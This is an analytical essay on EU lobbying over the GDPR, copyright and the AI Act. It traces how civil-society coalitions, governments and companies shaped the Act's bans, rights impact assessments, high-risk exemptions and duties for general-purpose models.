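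Companies can also show that a rule is workable, which matters most to groups that want to add a duty. Legislators worry less that a rule will ruin an industry if part of that industry already follows it. The firms that backed the GDPR helped in this way, and companies that buy AI models could do the same for groups seeking duties for the companies that build them. Such evidence can also hurt an alliance that wants to block a rule. YouTube's Content ID was the best available evidence that large platforms could filter uploads, and supporters of Article 13 of the draft Copyright Directive often cited it.

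Lobbying alongside companies can damage a rights group's reputation. Hanegraaff, Pritoni and Crepaz (2025) surveyed about 2,000 interest groups for *The Logic of Brokerage* and argue that working with opponents can bring a group insider status but puts its reputation and its members' loyalty at risk. EDRi opposed Article 13 before YouTube began its campaign, yet it still had to spend the last weeks before the vote denying that it was a front. It would have faced this accusation even without any contact with Google, because the two held the same position. A formal coalition with company funding makes the accusation much harder to answer.

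The other drawback is that allies can jointly demand only what both sides accept. In both cases they asked for less regulation, with a lighter duty to track down copies of personal data in one and no Article 13 in the other. Neither demand would have required platforms to restore lawful posts or refuse bad requests, so rights groups had to win those protections without their allies, and over the GDPR they mostly did not. The partner with more money usually also has more say in which compromise is good enough. An alliance with industry can even divide rights groups. BEUC wanted companies to track down the copies of a person's data, while EDRi was among those who told lawmakers that companies shouldn't have to.

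## The AI Act's bans and rights impact assessments

Rights groups asked for stricter rules in the AI Act and had few allies in business, whereas in the fights over copyright and the right to be forgotten they had asked for lighter rules with large companies on their side. Governments were their main opponents on the AI Act demands they cared about most.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Article 6 defines two kinds of high-risk system. The first is safety parts of products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, and the second is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must assess the risks of a high-risk system, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Deployers,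 the organisations that use the system, have fewer duties. Chatbots and deepfakes require little more than a notice, and most other AI systems face no new duties. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI models in the same talks as the bans. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act, so the 2024 wording of some articles is out of date.

### Opinions before there was a proposal

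In 2020, a year before it proposed any AI rules, the Commission asked the public what those rules should contain. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, used the answers to measure how far companies and other organisations disagreed. They excluded private citizens, anonymous respondents and organisations outside the EU, which reduced the 1,216 responses to 505, about 40% of them from companies and business associations. Respondents had rated, from 1 to 5, the importance of six worries about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of ratings and estimated a typical score for each kind of organisation.

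| Kind of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated the requirements as important. Technology firms were about as willing to accept strict rules as other companies. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

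These scores are little help in explaining the fights that followed, because the questionnaire asked whether requirements such as human oversight mattered, not which uses to ban or who should check that companies comply. Some written comments came closer to these questions. PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants, wrote that an outside body should evaluate compliance, "and not on the basis of self-regulation". National governments, which were the strongest opponents of the bans, made their case in the Council rather than in the consultation.

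### The coalition's demands

In April 2021, the Commission proposed four bans, covering harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by the police. Kilian Gross, a Commission official, presented them to the Council's working party that September (Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*).

EDRi (2021) sent the Commission an analysis and a first set of recommendations in August. On 30 November, EDRi and more than 100 other organisations published a joint statement asking lawmakers to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, emotion recognition and predictive policing, and to require deployers to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them. The fifth demand, that providers should not be able to exempt their own systems from the high-risk category, came later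 because the Commission's proposal did not allow such exemptions.

Sarah Chander led the core group that ran the campaign for more than three years, according to Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Its members included EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty, AlgorithmWatch, Bits of Freedom and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. Organisations led on subjects they knew. Fair Trials, a criminal justice charity, led on predictive policing, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote detailed criteria for the impact assessments.

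The coalition also had official allies. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on AI surveillance based on biometric data in a joint opinion on the proposal (Pingen 2021, *EDPB/EDPS Joint Opinion on Commission's AI Proposal*). That October, Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution against the automated recognition of people in public spaces. Many members therefore agreed with the coalition on facial recognition before it published its joint statement, which makes it harder to credit the statement with Parliament's later position.

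### Five demands in four texts

| Demand | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition in public | Banned for police, with three exceptions | Banned for police, with wider exceptions | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for police, with three exceptions, mostly narrower than the Commission's |
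| Ban emotion recognition | No ban | No ban | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except "for medical or safety reasons" |
| Ban predictive policing | No ban | No ban | Banned if based on profiling, personality traits, location or past offences | Banned if "based solely on" profiling or personality traits |
| Require rights impact assessments | No | No | For nearly all Annex III systems | For public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
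| No self-exemption from the high-risk category | No exemption | Exempt if the system's output is "purely accessory" to a decision | Exempt if there is no "significant risk" and the provider notifies the authority | Exempt if there is no "significant risk" and the provider records its reasons |

The coalition got part of what it wanted on the first four demands, but on the fifth it ended up worse off than under the Commission's proposal.

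#### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. The Commission proposed banning the police from using it except to look for crime victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of serious crimes. The European Parliament deleted all three exceptions. It also deleted the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", so its ban covered shops and stadiums too. The centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to restore some exceptions on the day of the vote. Parliament then adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the procedure.

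The text that the Council of the EU and Parliament finally adopted follows the Commission's structure but has tighter conditions.

| Condition | Commission, 2021 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes whose suspects police may look for | 32 types, if the maximum sentence is at least three years | 16 types, if the maximum sentence is at least four years |
| Approval by a judge or independent authority in urgent cases | During or after use, with no deadline | Police must request it within 24 hours |
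| Rights impact assessment before use | No | Yes, even in urgent cases |
| National law permitting the use | Necessary | Necessary |

Commissioner Thierry Breton called the result "a full ban…with only three exceptions". According to Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, it was anything but a full ban. Amnesty and its partners went further, writing in a joint analysis that the Act paves the way to legalise some uses for the first time in the EU. That is partly right, because the Act gives governments a list of acceptable purposes, which makes it easier to defend a national law permitting such uses. But police can't rely on the Act alone. If a country passes no such law, the ban there has no exceptions, and governments may also adopt stricter rules than the Act's.

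#### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software guesses what people feel from their faces, voices or movements. The Commission's proposal listed police and border uses as high-risk, and otherwise required only that deployers tell people about the system. The Council's position had no ban either. Parliament's position would have banned systems that infer emotions "in the areas of law enforcement, border management, in workplace and education institutions". The final law bans them only "in the areas of workplace and education institutions".

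Of the five demands, this is the easiest loss to explain, because negotiators removed the two areas where police and border guards would use the technology. Access Now blames pressure from member states. The coalition objected that the remaining ban protects employees and pupils but not asylum seekers or suspects, who have less power to refuse. Access Now also criticised the exception for medical or safety reasons, under which a school could install an "aggression detection" system and call it a safety measure. Companies already sell these systems, and some have rated images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men.

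#### Predictive policing

Fair Trials first called for a ban on predictive systems in policing and criminal justice in 2021, and campaigned for it with EDRi and more than 50 other organisations. The two rapporteurs included a ban in their draft report of April 2022, and Parliament kept a ban in its position.

Parliament's text would have banned police from using software that rates residents' risk of committing burglary from their age, address and debts. The final law also bans this if the rating rests only on such a profile. The ban does not apply if officers already have facts that link a man to a burglary and use the software to support their own assessment of those facts. Nor does it cover software that predicts which streets burglars will target. Police across Europe use such area-based systems widely, according to Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction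 systems*, which cites evidence that they reinforce racism in policing. Fair Trials called the partial ban "a small victory" and said governments had pushed hard in the trilogues to remove or water down many of the bans.

### The governments' case for the exceptions

Supporters of live facial recognition argued that some searches are worth the intrusion. The law's recitals justify the exceptions by "a substantial public interest, the importance of which outweighs the risks". If an abducted child may be passing through a railway station, software that searches the station's cameras could find her sooner than officers could. Rights groups answered that the software must scan everybody in the station, and that once the cameras are in place, police will find more reasons to use them. The two sides disagree about whether the safeguards will hold, so a single successful search would not settle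 the question.

In a paper on AI and internal security, the Council of the EU (2021) acknowledged that some uses of AI interfere with fundamental rights and may cause harm. Governments disagreed with each other. Germany's governing parties had promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to seek an EU ban on biometric recognition in public spaces. In the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), the German government supported the Council's text but said it needed improvements.

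The broadest exception excludes national security from the Act entirely. The Commission had proposed excluding only military systems. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, the Council added defence and national security because several member states wanted it. They argued that the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) replied that a blanket exemption goes beyond the treaties. In a 2020 case about telephone data, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

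The exemption covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service lends its software to the ordinary police, the Act applies. The coalition's more practical worry was that member states lack clear procedures for checking whether a government's national security claim is genuine.

Police and migration authorities also won exceptions from duties that apply to everyone else. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, since openness could reveal their methods to criminals. That argument is reasonable for details of a current investigation, but weaker for the fact that a force uses a certain kind of software, which the public also can't find in the database. The Act also requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive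 this requirement for policing, borders and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The case for police use of emotion recognition is the weakest. ECNL notes that experts have called the technology pseudo-science. If they are right, it would not help the police find anybody, and a substantial public interest could hardly outweigh its risks.

### The impact assessment, which the coalition did win

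Parliament added the fundamental rights impact assessment, which neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed, and it became Article 27 of the final law. Before using a high-risk system, a deployer must describe how and for how long it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. It must then notify the authority of the results.

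The trilogue narrowed the duty to carry out a rights impact assessment. Parliament's version covered every deployer of an Annex III system except those running critical infrastructure. The final version covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that uses software to rank job applicants must do an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software does not have to.

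The duty also became weaker. Parliament's text required deployers that could not find a way to reduce the risks to "refrain from putting the high-risk AI system into use", but the final law does not. Amnesty and its partners point out that deployers only have to plan what they will do if a risk materialises, and do not have to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Parliament's version would also have required most deployers to involve representatives of the people affected and give them six weeks to respond. Negotiators removed this requirement from the article late in the process. A recital now says that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", but no authority can enforce it.

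The coalition has a better claim to influence on the impact assessments than on the bans. It asked for them in writing in 2021, and Parliament's position included them, while the Commission's proposal and the Council's position did not. ECNL credits two years of advocacy by itself and its EDRi coalition partners, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal* credits civil society's efforts. These are the groups' own accounts, and the idea was not entirely new, because the GDPR already required companies to assess the impact of risky data processing. That precedent probably helped, since negotiators could extend a procedure that public bodies already knew. The assessments also put little burden on the technology industry, because they are required of the organisations that use AI rather than those that sell it.

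### Who decides whether a system is high-risk

The Commission's proposal classified every system for a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Companies feared, with some reason, that this would cover trivial tools. Software that sorts job applications into folders by vacancy is a recruitment tool, but it can hardly do as much harm as software that rejects candidates.

In 2022 the Council responded by exempting systems whose output is "purely accessory" to the decision. BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of national employers' organisations, particularly praised the Council's decisions on classifying high-risk systems but remained concerned about the direction of the law as a whole. Parliament also exempted systems that pose no significant risk, but a provider that thought its system was exempt had to notify the national authority, which had three months to object. A provider that misclassified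 its system and put it on sale before the three months were over faced a fine.

The final Article 6(3) exempts a system that "does not pose a significant risk of harm". It applies to systems that do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
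- prepare the ground for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it does one of these things. Software that scores candidates on their personal characteristics is therefore high-risk, while the folder-sorting software is probably exempt. Systems in between are harder to classify. Software that summarises each application for a recruiter could count as preparatory, but a recruiter who reads only the summary has in effect left much of the decision to the software.

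The provider makes this judgement itself. It must record its reasons and register the system, but it can start selling without approval. The authority can check later and fine a provider that exempted its system to avoid the rules. Parliament's text would have given the authority a chance to object before the sale, but under the final law it must first notice a problem.

Access Now says that industry and governments both lobbied for this filter because they were worried about the growing high-risk list. If so, the rights groups' efforts to lengthen the list helped create the demand for an exemption from it. The groups had strong support for opposing the filter, including a letter from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and a negative opinion from Parliament's own Legal Service. The Brussels office of CDT, which had sided with companies over the right to be forgotten, proposed requiring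 providers to submit a rights impact assessment to prove their systems were not high-risk, according to the European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*.

None of this succeeded, largely because Parliament and the Council had both accepted some exemption before the trilogues began, so negotiators only had to agree on its conditions. There is good evidence that industry wanted the filter. It is less certain that industry lobbying caused it, because governments would also have to apply the high-risk rules to their own systems and so had reason to want a shorter list.

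### Thirty-six hours in December

The last trilogue ran from 6 December 2023 to around midnight on 8 December. Negotiators spent more than 36 hours behind closed doors, the first 22 without a break. According to ECNL, after the sleepless night the Council Presidency pressed Parliament's team to accept far-reaching compromises on national security and law enforcement that nobody had discussed in the preparatory meetings. AlgorithmWatch lists the bans among the most contested subjects of the final talks.

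Fatigue may have mattered, but the governments also had the stronger bargaining position on these points. They wanted an AI Act too, but few needed one that restricted their own police. If the talks had failed, there would have been no AI Act, and the police could have kept using facial recognition and emotion recognition within the limits of data protection and national law. Parliament would have lost all its additions. It also had less time, with European elections due in June 2024.

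Parliament did win some concessions, and the final list of bans is considerably longer than the Commission's. It includes bans on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and on systems that use biometric data to infer a person's political opinions or sexual orientation. Parliament probably accepted some losses in exchange for gains, though no public record shows which.

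The negotiators announced a political agreement before the legal text was finished. Officials and advisers drafted the details in technical meetings in December and January, and rights groups warned that these details could determine how effective the bans would be. The French government said it would continue discussions to preserve the capacity for innovation. Daniel Leufer of Access Now wrote on 9 December that the latest leaked version of the predictive policing ban was so vague that it would not ban any existing system.

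The rules on recorded footage show why the drafting mattered. When police run facial recognition on stored video, they can reconstruct where a person has been for weeks. Parliament's position allowed this only with a judge's prior authorisation and only for a specific serious crime that had already taken place. ECNL reported that Parliament's December press release described the agreed rule as limited to suspects of serious crimes. In the adopted law, police need authorisation to search for a person suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence", which need not be serious, and they may request it up to 48 hours later. They need no authorisation for the first identification of a suspect if they have verifiable facts linked to the offence. Either the press release overstated what Parliament had won or the drafters changed the rule afterwards, and in both cases the public learned the actual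 rule only after the announcement.

### The coalition's scorecard

On 3 April 2024 the coalition published a joint analysis comparing the law with the coalition's demands. These were its main judgements, apart from the five already described.

| Demand | Coalition's verdict |
|---|---|
| Accessibility for people with disabilities | Met for high-risk systems, but not for others |
| A public register of high-risk systems | Public bodies must register their use of a system, but private deployers need not |
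| Rights for people affected by AI | A right to complain and to receive an explanation, but doubtful enforcement |
| Same rules for exported systems | Not met, since EU companies may export systems that are banned in the EU |
| Protection for migrants | Weak or absent, with large migration databases exempt until 2030 |
| Transparency about energy use | A first step, mainly for makers of general-purpose models |

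The coalition claims to have persuaded lawmakers to adopt the impact assessment and the duty on deployers to register. These are duties to assess and disclose, and neither stops anyone from using a system. The demand for accessibility also succeeded, and it had no prominent opponent.

The scorecard takes the coalition's own demands as its baseline, so almost every compromise counts as a failure. The coalition gained a good deal compared with the reversion point, which had no specific bans on AI practices and no duty to assess AI's effect on rights in general. The scorecard is also too harsh in places. It criticises the lack of a way for public interest organisations to lodge complaints, but Article 85 gives that right to "any natural or legal person", which seems to include an NGO. Its criticism of the migration rules is more justified. As Access Now acknowledged, Parliament had been reluctant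 to ban the most dangerous systems at borders, so the negotiators had little to defend there.

The bans were the first part of the Act to take effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 179*, they apply from 2 February 2025, while the Act as a whole was due to apply from August 2026.

### Whether the form of a demand matters

In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) offers a different explanation of who got what, arguing that EU lawmaking filters demands by their form. A request for a specific duty, such as keeping records, can go straight into an article, whereas a call for trustworthy AI or European leadership must first be made more concrete.

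To test this, Lake used a fixed set of rules to find sentences that expressed a policy belief in 326 position papers from the 2020 consultation. About 9% of all sentences qualified, and each was assigned a theme such as innovation, fundamental rights or regulatory design. A clustering program then sorted the papers into six groups with similar emphases. These groups only partly matched the types of organisation. NGOs wrote about 44% of the papers in the rights group, and companies and business associations wrote about 70% of those in the industry group. Lake then compared each group's mix of themes with the Commission's 2020 white paper and with the adopted law.

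As the AI Act moved from white paper to law, its text stayed closest to papers about standards, oversight and the design of the rules. It moved furthest from papers in the industry and innovation groups, with the rights group in between. The rights group's concerns survived where lawmakers could turn them into bans, oversight requirements or procedures, but its broader ethical language faded.

This fits the history of the impact assessment, for which ECNL supplied detailed criteria rather than a general appeal for accountability. But the method favors technical papers. A white paper discusses goals and a law assigns duties, so papers about duties will look more like the law even if nobody in Brussels read them. Comparing themes also misses which side a paper takes, since papers for and against a ban can both be about bans. The industry group's loss of ground therefore does not mean that industry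 lost. Article 6(3) takes up less than a page of the law but was among the most valuable things companies obtained. Lake says the results show similarity, not influence.

The five demands also suggest a limit to the theory. All were specific enough to write into an article, and a complete ban on live facial recognition is among the easiest rules to draft and enforce. Parliament's version was much shorter than the final one, which needs a list of crimes, an authorisation procedure and a deadline for emergencies. Governments preferred the complicated version because it let their police use the technology. Precise wording probably helped the coalition get its demands into Parliament's position, but it did not protect them from governments that wanted the opposite.

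## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

In December 2023, the day before they settled the bans, the negotiators agreed on a chapter that the Commission had not proposed. It places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. These models can do many kinds of task, and other firms build them into their own products. Safety groups had made the duties on developers their main goal. France, Germany and Italy had opposed them in writing less than three weeks earlier.

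### Why the 2021 proposal had no such rules

Under the Commission's proposal, a company's duties depended on what its AI system was for. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it fit none of the risk categories. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis published after the December deal, the proposal mentioned makers of these models only in a recital, under which suppliers of components such as "pre-trained models" should cooperate with the companies that build on them.

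The Commission saw no need for the law to define general-purpose systems "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes of Council meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the minutes for a report by Schyns (2023), *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*.

Under the proposal, a ten-person company that rented access to a large model and built a recruitment tool on it would have had to document the training data, test for bias and manage the risks, although only the model's maker had seen the data. A flaw in the model could carry over to every product built on it, and each small firm would have had to find it separately.

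The Future of Life Institute began campaigning in 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. In early 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London and Brussels, published a legal opinion and 18 recommendations for strengthening the Act. Governments were already discussing the subject by then. The Slovenian Presidency's draft of November 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose systems, and the French Presidency reversed this in 2022. The groups' papers may have helped, but there is no public evidence that they persuaded the French government, which took the opposite side a year later.

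### The Council's Article 4b

The French draft applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses. Makers would check their own compliance. According to the minutes of a meeting in May 2022, some governments welcomed the idea and others wanted such systems left out of the law. The Commission now supported including them.

American companies lobbied against the draft. Google told the Commission that it "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of general-purpose systems, and argued in a paper that July that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech Presidency that the law needed no section on general-purpose systems. In September, in a paper sent to the Czechs, the US government called the duties "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible".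 The similar wording could reflect coordination or just a common argument.

Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022. Its Article 4b kept the principle, but the requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in a later act, which Schyns expected to take at least a year and a half. Article 4c exempted companies whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

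### ChatGPT and Parliament's Article 28b

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before that vote, and by January it had more than 100 million users. Parliament was still working on its text after the Council had finished its own.

Members of Parliament disagreed widely in their 2022 amendments. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted to require only accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the European People's Party somewhat more. The conservative ECR group wanted no duties for general-purpose systems as such. In February 2023 Schyns expected Parliament to postpone the question as the Council had done, and called this "a win for Big Tech". But four months later, Parliament's position contained a detailed article on the subject.

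Article 28b covered "foundation models", Parliament's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Every maker of such a model, whatever its size, had to:

- work with independent experts to find and reduce the harm it could do to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law;
- check its training data for bias;
- test the model for qualities such as predictability and cybersecurity;
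- limit its energy use;
- document the model and the risks that remained.

Makers of generative models also had to disclose that content was AI-generated, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

Members of Parliament met mostly with companies while they were writing these rules. Schyns counted 1,012 lobby meetings on AI that members had recorded by mid-January 2023, 56% of them with companies and trade associations. Google had 28, BEUC 18 and EDRi 11. No safety group was among the ten most frequent visitors. The corporate share rose to 66% during 2023, according to *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by a Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner. The counts are incomplete because most members may choose whether to report meetings. Nothing in them suggests that the side with more meetings was getting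 its way in Parliament.

### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

In July 2023, as the trilogues began, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out the institute's demands. The table compares them with the two opening positions and the adopted law.

| Subject | Future of Life Institute, July 2023 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
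| Evaluation | Outside assessors certify every general-purpose system before release | Makers check their own systems | All foundation models, with independent experts | Makers evaluate their own models, only if systemic risk |
| Risk mitigation | Parliament's duties, for all general-purpose systems | High-risk rules, to be adapted later | All foundation models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Incidents | Automatic logs; users report dangerous events to the maker | No specific duty to report | No specific duty to report | Makers report serious incidents to the AI Office, only if systemic risk |
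| Cybersecurity | Parliament's duty, for all general-purpose systems | High-risk rules, to be adapted later | All foundation models | Only models with systemic risk, including their physical infrastructure |
| Open source | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt from most documentation duties, unless systemic risk |
| Escape by disclaimer | Delete Article 4c | Allowed | No such clause | No such clause for models |
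| Enforcement | An independent EU agency | A board of national representatives | An independent AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission |

The institute got less than it asked for in nearly every row. It also wanted "know your customer" checks, under which a maker would ask business customers how they planned to use the model, check on them regularly and cut off access if necessary. Brakel and Uuk pointed out that Microsoft had proposed a version of this and that OpenAI had spoken in favour. They also cited statements by OpenAI and Anthropic supporting independent audits. Neither the checks nor the audits became a duty, so a company's public support for an idea did not mean that lawmakers would adopt it.

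It did better on the definition. Brakel and Uuk warned that Parliament's wording might miss a model that its maker offered only as its own chatbot, which would reward companies for keeping their models away from European firms. They wanted one category that applied however a company released its model, and the final definition works this way. The wording is not good evidence of influence, though, because Brakel and Uuk had assembled their definition from the Council's and Parliament's drafts.

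The incident rule went further than either opening position. Bas had complained in *RCG Position Paper* (October 2023) that all the drafts neglected what makers should do after release, including reporting serious incidents. Bas wrote for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on catastrophic risks. The later rule matches this request, but the Act already required incident reports for high-risk systems, so the drafters had an existing rule to draw on.

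### The November revolt

Negotiators at the trilogue of 24 October 2023 nearly agreed on tiers, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that the Spanish Presidency proposed the stricter rules for "high-impact" models and also wanted to end the exemptions for open-source models.

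Companies that would fall into the upper tier objected to it. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems "at scale" and questioned whether the proposed thresholds measured risk. The German and French digital associations, Bitkom and Numeum (2023), asked lawmakers to uphold the risk-based approach, which in this debate usually meant regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

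The talks broke down around 10 November. At a technical meeting, France and Germany, joined by Italy, turned against any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's team left two hours early. Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's adviser, is quoted in the IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* as saying he would have put the law's chance of passing at 0% to 10% that day, and at about 50% a few days later.

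*AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributed the turn to pressure from national AI companies. Two stood out, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. Aleph Alpha's investors included SAP and Bosch, and Fortune (2023) called the German government its enthusiastic champion. Mistral, a start-up, opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer under Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Emmanuel Macron. O had also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

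Their governments set out the new position on 18 November in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier system, arguing that the risk lies in how people apply AI. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, limits and test results, and an EU body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could consider them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes without correcting the breaches.

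The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) answered that model cards were already common and that developers write their own. It pointed out that the Commission could do nothing when X, formerly Twitter, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. AI researchers sent the German government a similar warning, and a group of scholars, think tanks and civil society organisations endorsed the Spanish approach. BDI and MEDEF, the general industry federations of Germany and France, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers.

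Parliament also rejected the paper, and its negotiators cancelled a meeting on 20 November. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that statutory rules would not win a qualified majority in the Council. By then the Commission had circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the duties and let companies comply through codes of practice. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress.

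### The December compromise and the 10^25 threshold

The next day, the Presidency sent the ambassadors a full draft, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It described the obligations as "very limited". Makers of any general-purpose model would have to evaluate and document it, give information to firms building on it, respect copyright law and summarise their training data. If the model posed "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm from the most capable models, they would also have to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Companies could show that they complied by following a code of practice approved by the Commission.

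The code was the main concession to the three governments, which had wanted codes to replace statutory duties. The draft instead kept the duties in the law, and a company that did not follow the code had to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

Negotiators agreed on the chapter on 7 December, before they turned to policing, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*. The law presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. The total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they ran. The table shows what different limits would mean for a company with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second.

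| Limit | Where it appeared | Training time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Bas's proposal, October 2023 | 28 hours |
| 10^25 | Final law | 12 days |
| 10^26 | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | 116 days |

A company whose model passes the limit must notify the Commission. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also place a model below the limit in the upper tier on other grounds, such as its test scores or number of users. It can change the limit, and will probably need to, because companies keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Bas noted that some specialised systems, such as models for drug discovery, need far less computation and can still be dangerous.

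The final text set the limit for the upper tier at a tenth of the November draft's level, which put more models in that tier. But it required only the makers of those models to evaluate them, while the draft had required all makers to do so. LexBlog reported after the deal that the scope of the open-source exemption was still unclear. Under the adopted law, makers of open-source models below the upper tier need only a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

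### Whether downstream firms wanted the duties

Companies that build on general-purpose models had good reason to want duties for the models' makers. The recruitment firm described earlier would save money if the maker had to test the model and hand over documentation. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, began making this argument in 2022. That September, BSA, a software lobby founded by Microsoft, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the rules on general-purpose AI. The alliance's secretary general told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign, and that the alliance advised them against it because small firms would gain nothing. In its reply to the three governments, the Future of Life Institute cited the alliance as speaking for 45,000 enterprises. The Ada Lovelace Institute also cited small firms' interests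 in arguing for Article 28b.

Other associations took the opposite side. Allied for Startups, which Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sponsor, signed BSA's letter. But it said that its positions came from its start-up members and that the rules would cover many European start-ups too. The German AI Association (2023) called the draft Act disproportionate. CCIA Europe led 15 associations that represented AI developers, deployers and users in asking for rules that applied only to high-risk uses. BDI and MEDEF also had many members that would buy AI rather than develop it.

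So business was divided, but not simply between companies that make models and companies that use them. A small firm that only uses other companies' models benefits from duties on the makers, while one that trains its own would have to comply with them. Large industrial companies could have benefited as customers, but their federations still opposed the rules. Bosch, an investor in Aleph Alpha, had interests on both sides.

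Only the DIGITAL SME Alliance clearly backed binding duties, so the split can't have mattered much. The split did give safety groups an answer to the claim that regulation hurts small European firms. It may also have helped protect the duty these firms needed most, which was to inform firms that build on a model. Even the three governments accepted that information should flow between makers and users. There is no sign that small firms affected the duties on risk mitigation or incident reporting.

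### Why binding duties survived

ChatGPT's launch largely explains why Parliament wrote Article 28b. The Council finished its text days after the launch and postponed the question of how to regulate general-purpose models, while Parliament finished six months later and addressed it. Schyns's failed prediction of February 2023 is better evidence for the effect of public attention than a count of headlines, because it records what a close observer expected before the public debate had its full effect. Parliament had also been friendlier than the Council to civil society on the rest of the Act, so attention may not explain the whole difference. Nor does it explain why the three governments later turned against the rules, since public attention was still high when they did.

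Parliament's refusal to accept the joint paper in November was probably decisive. If its negotiators had accepted it, the law would have contained model cards and codes without sanctions. They gave up much of Article 28b but kept the principle that the duties must be law. They also had a detailed text to bargain with because Parliament, unlike the Council, had not postponed the question.

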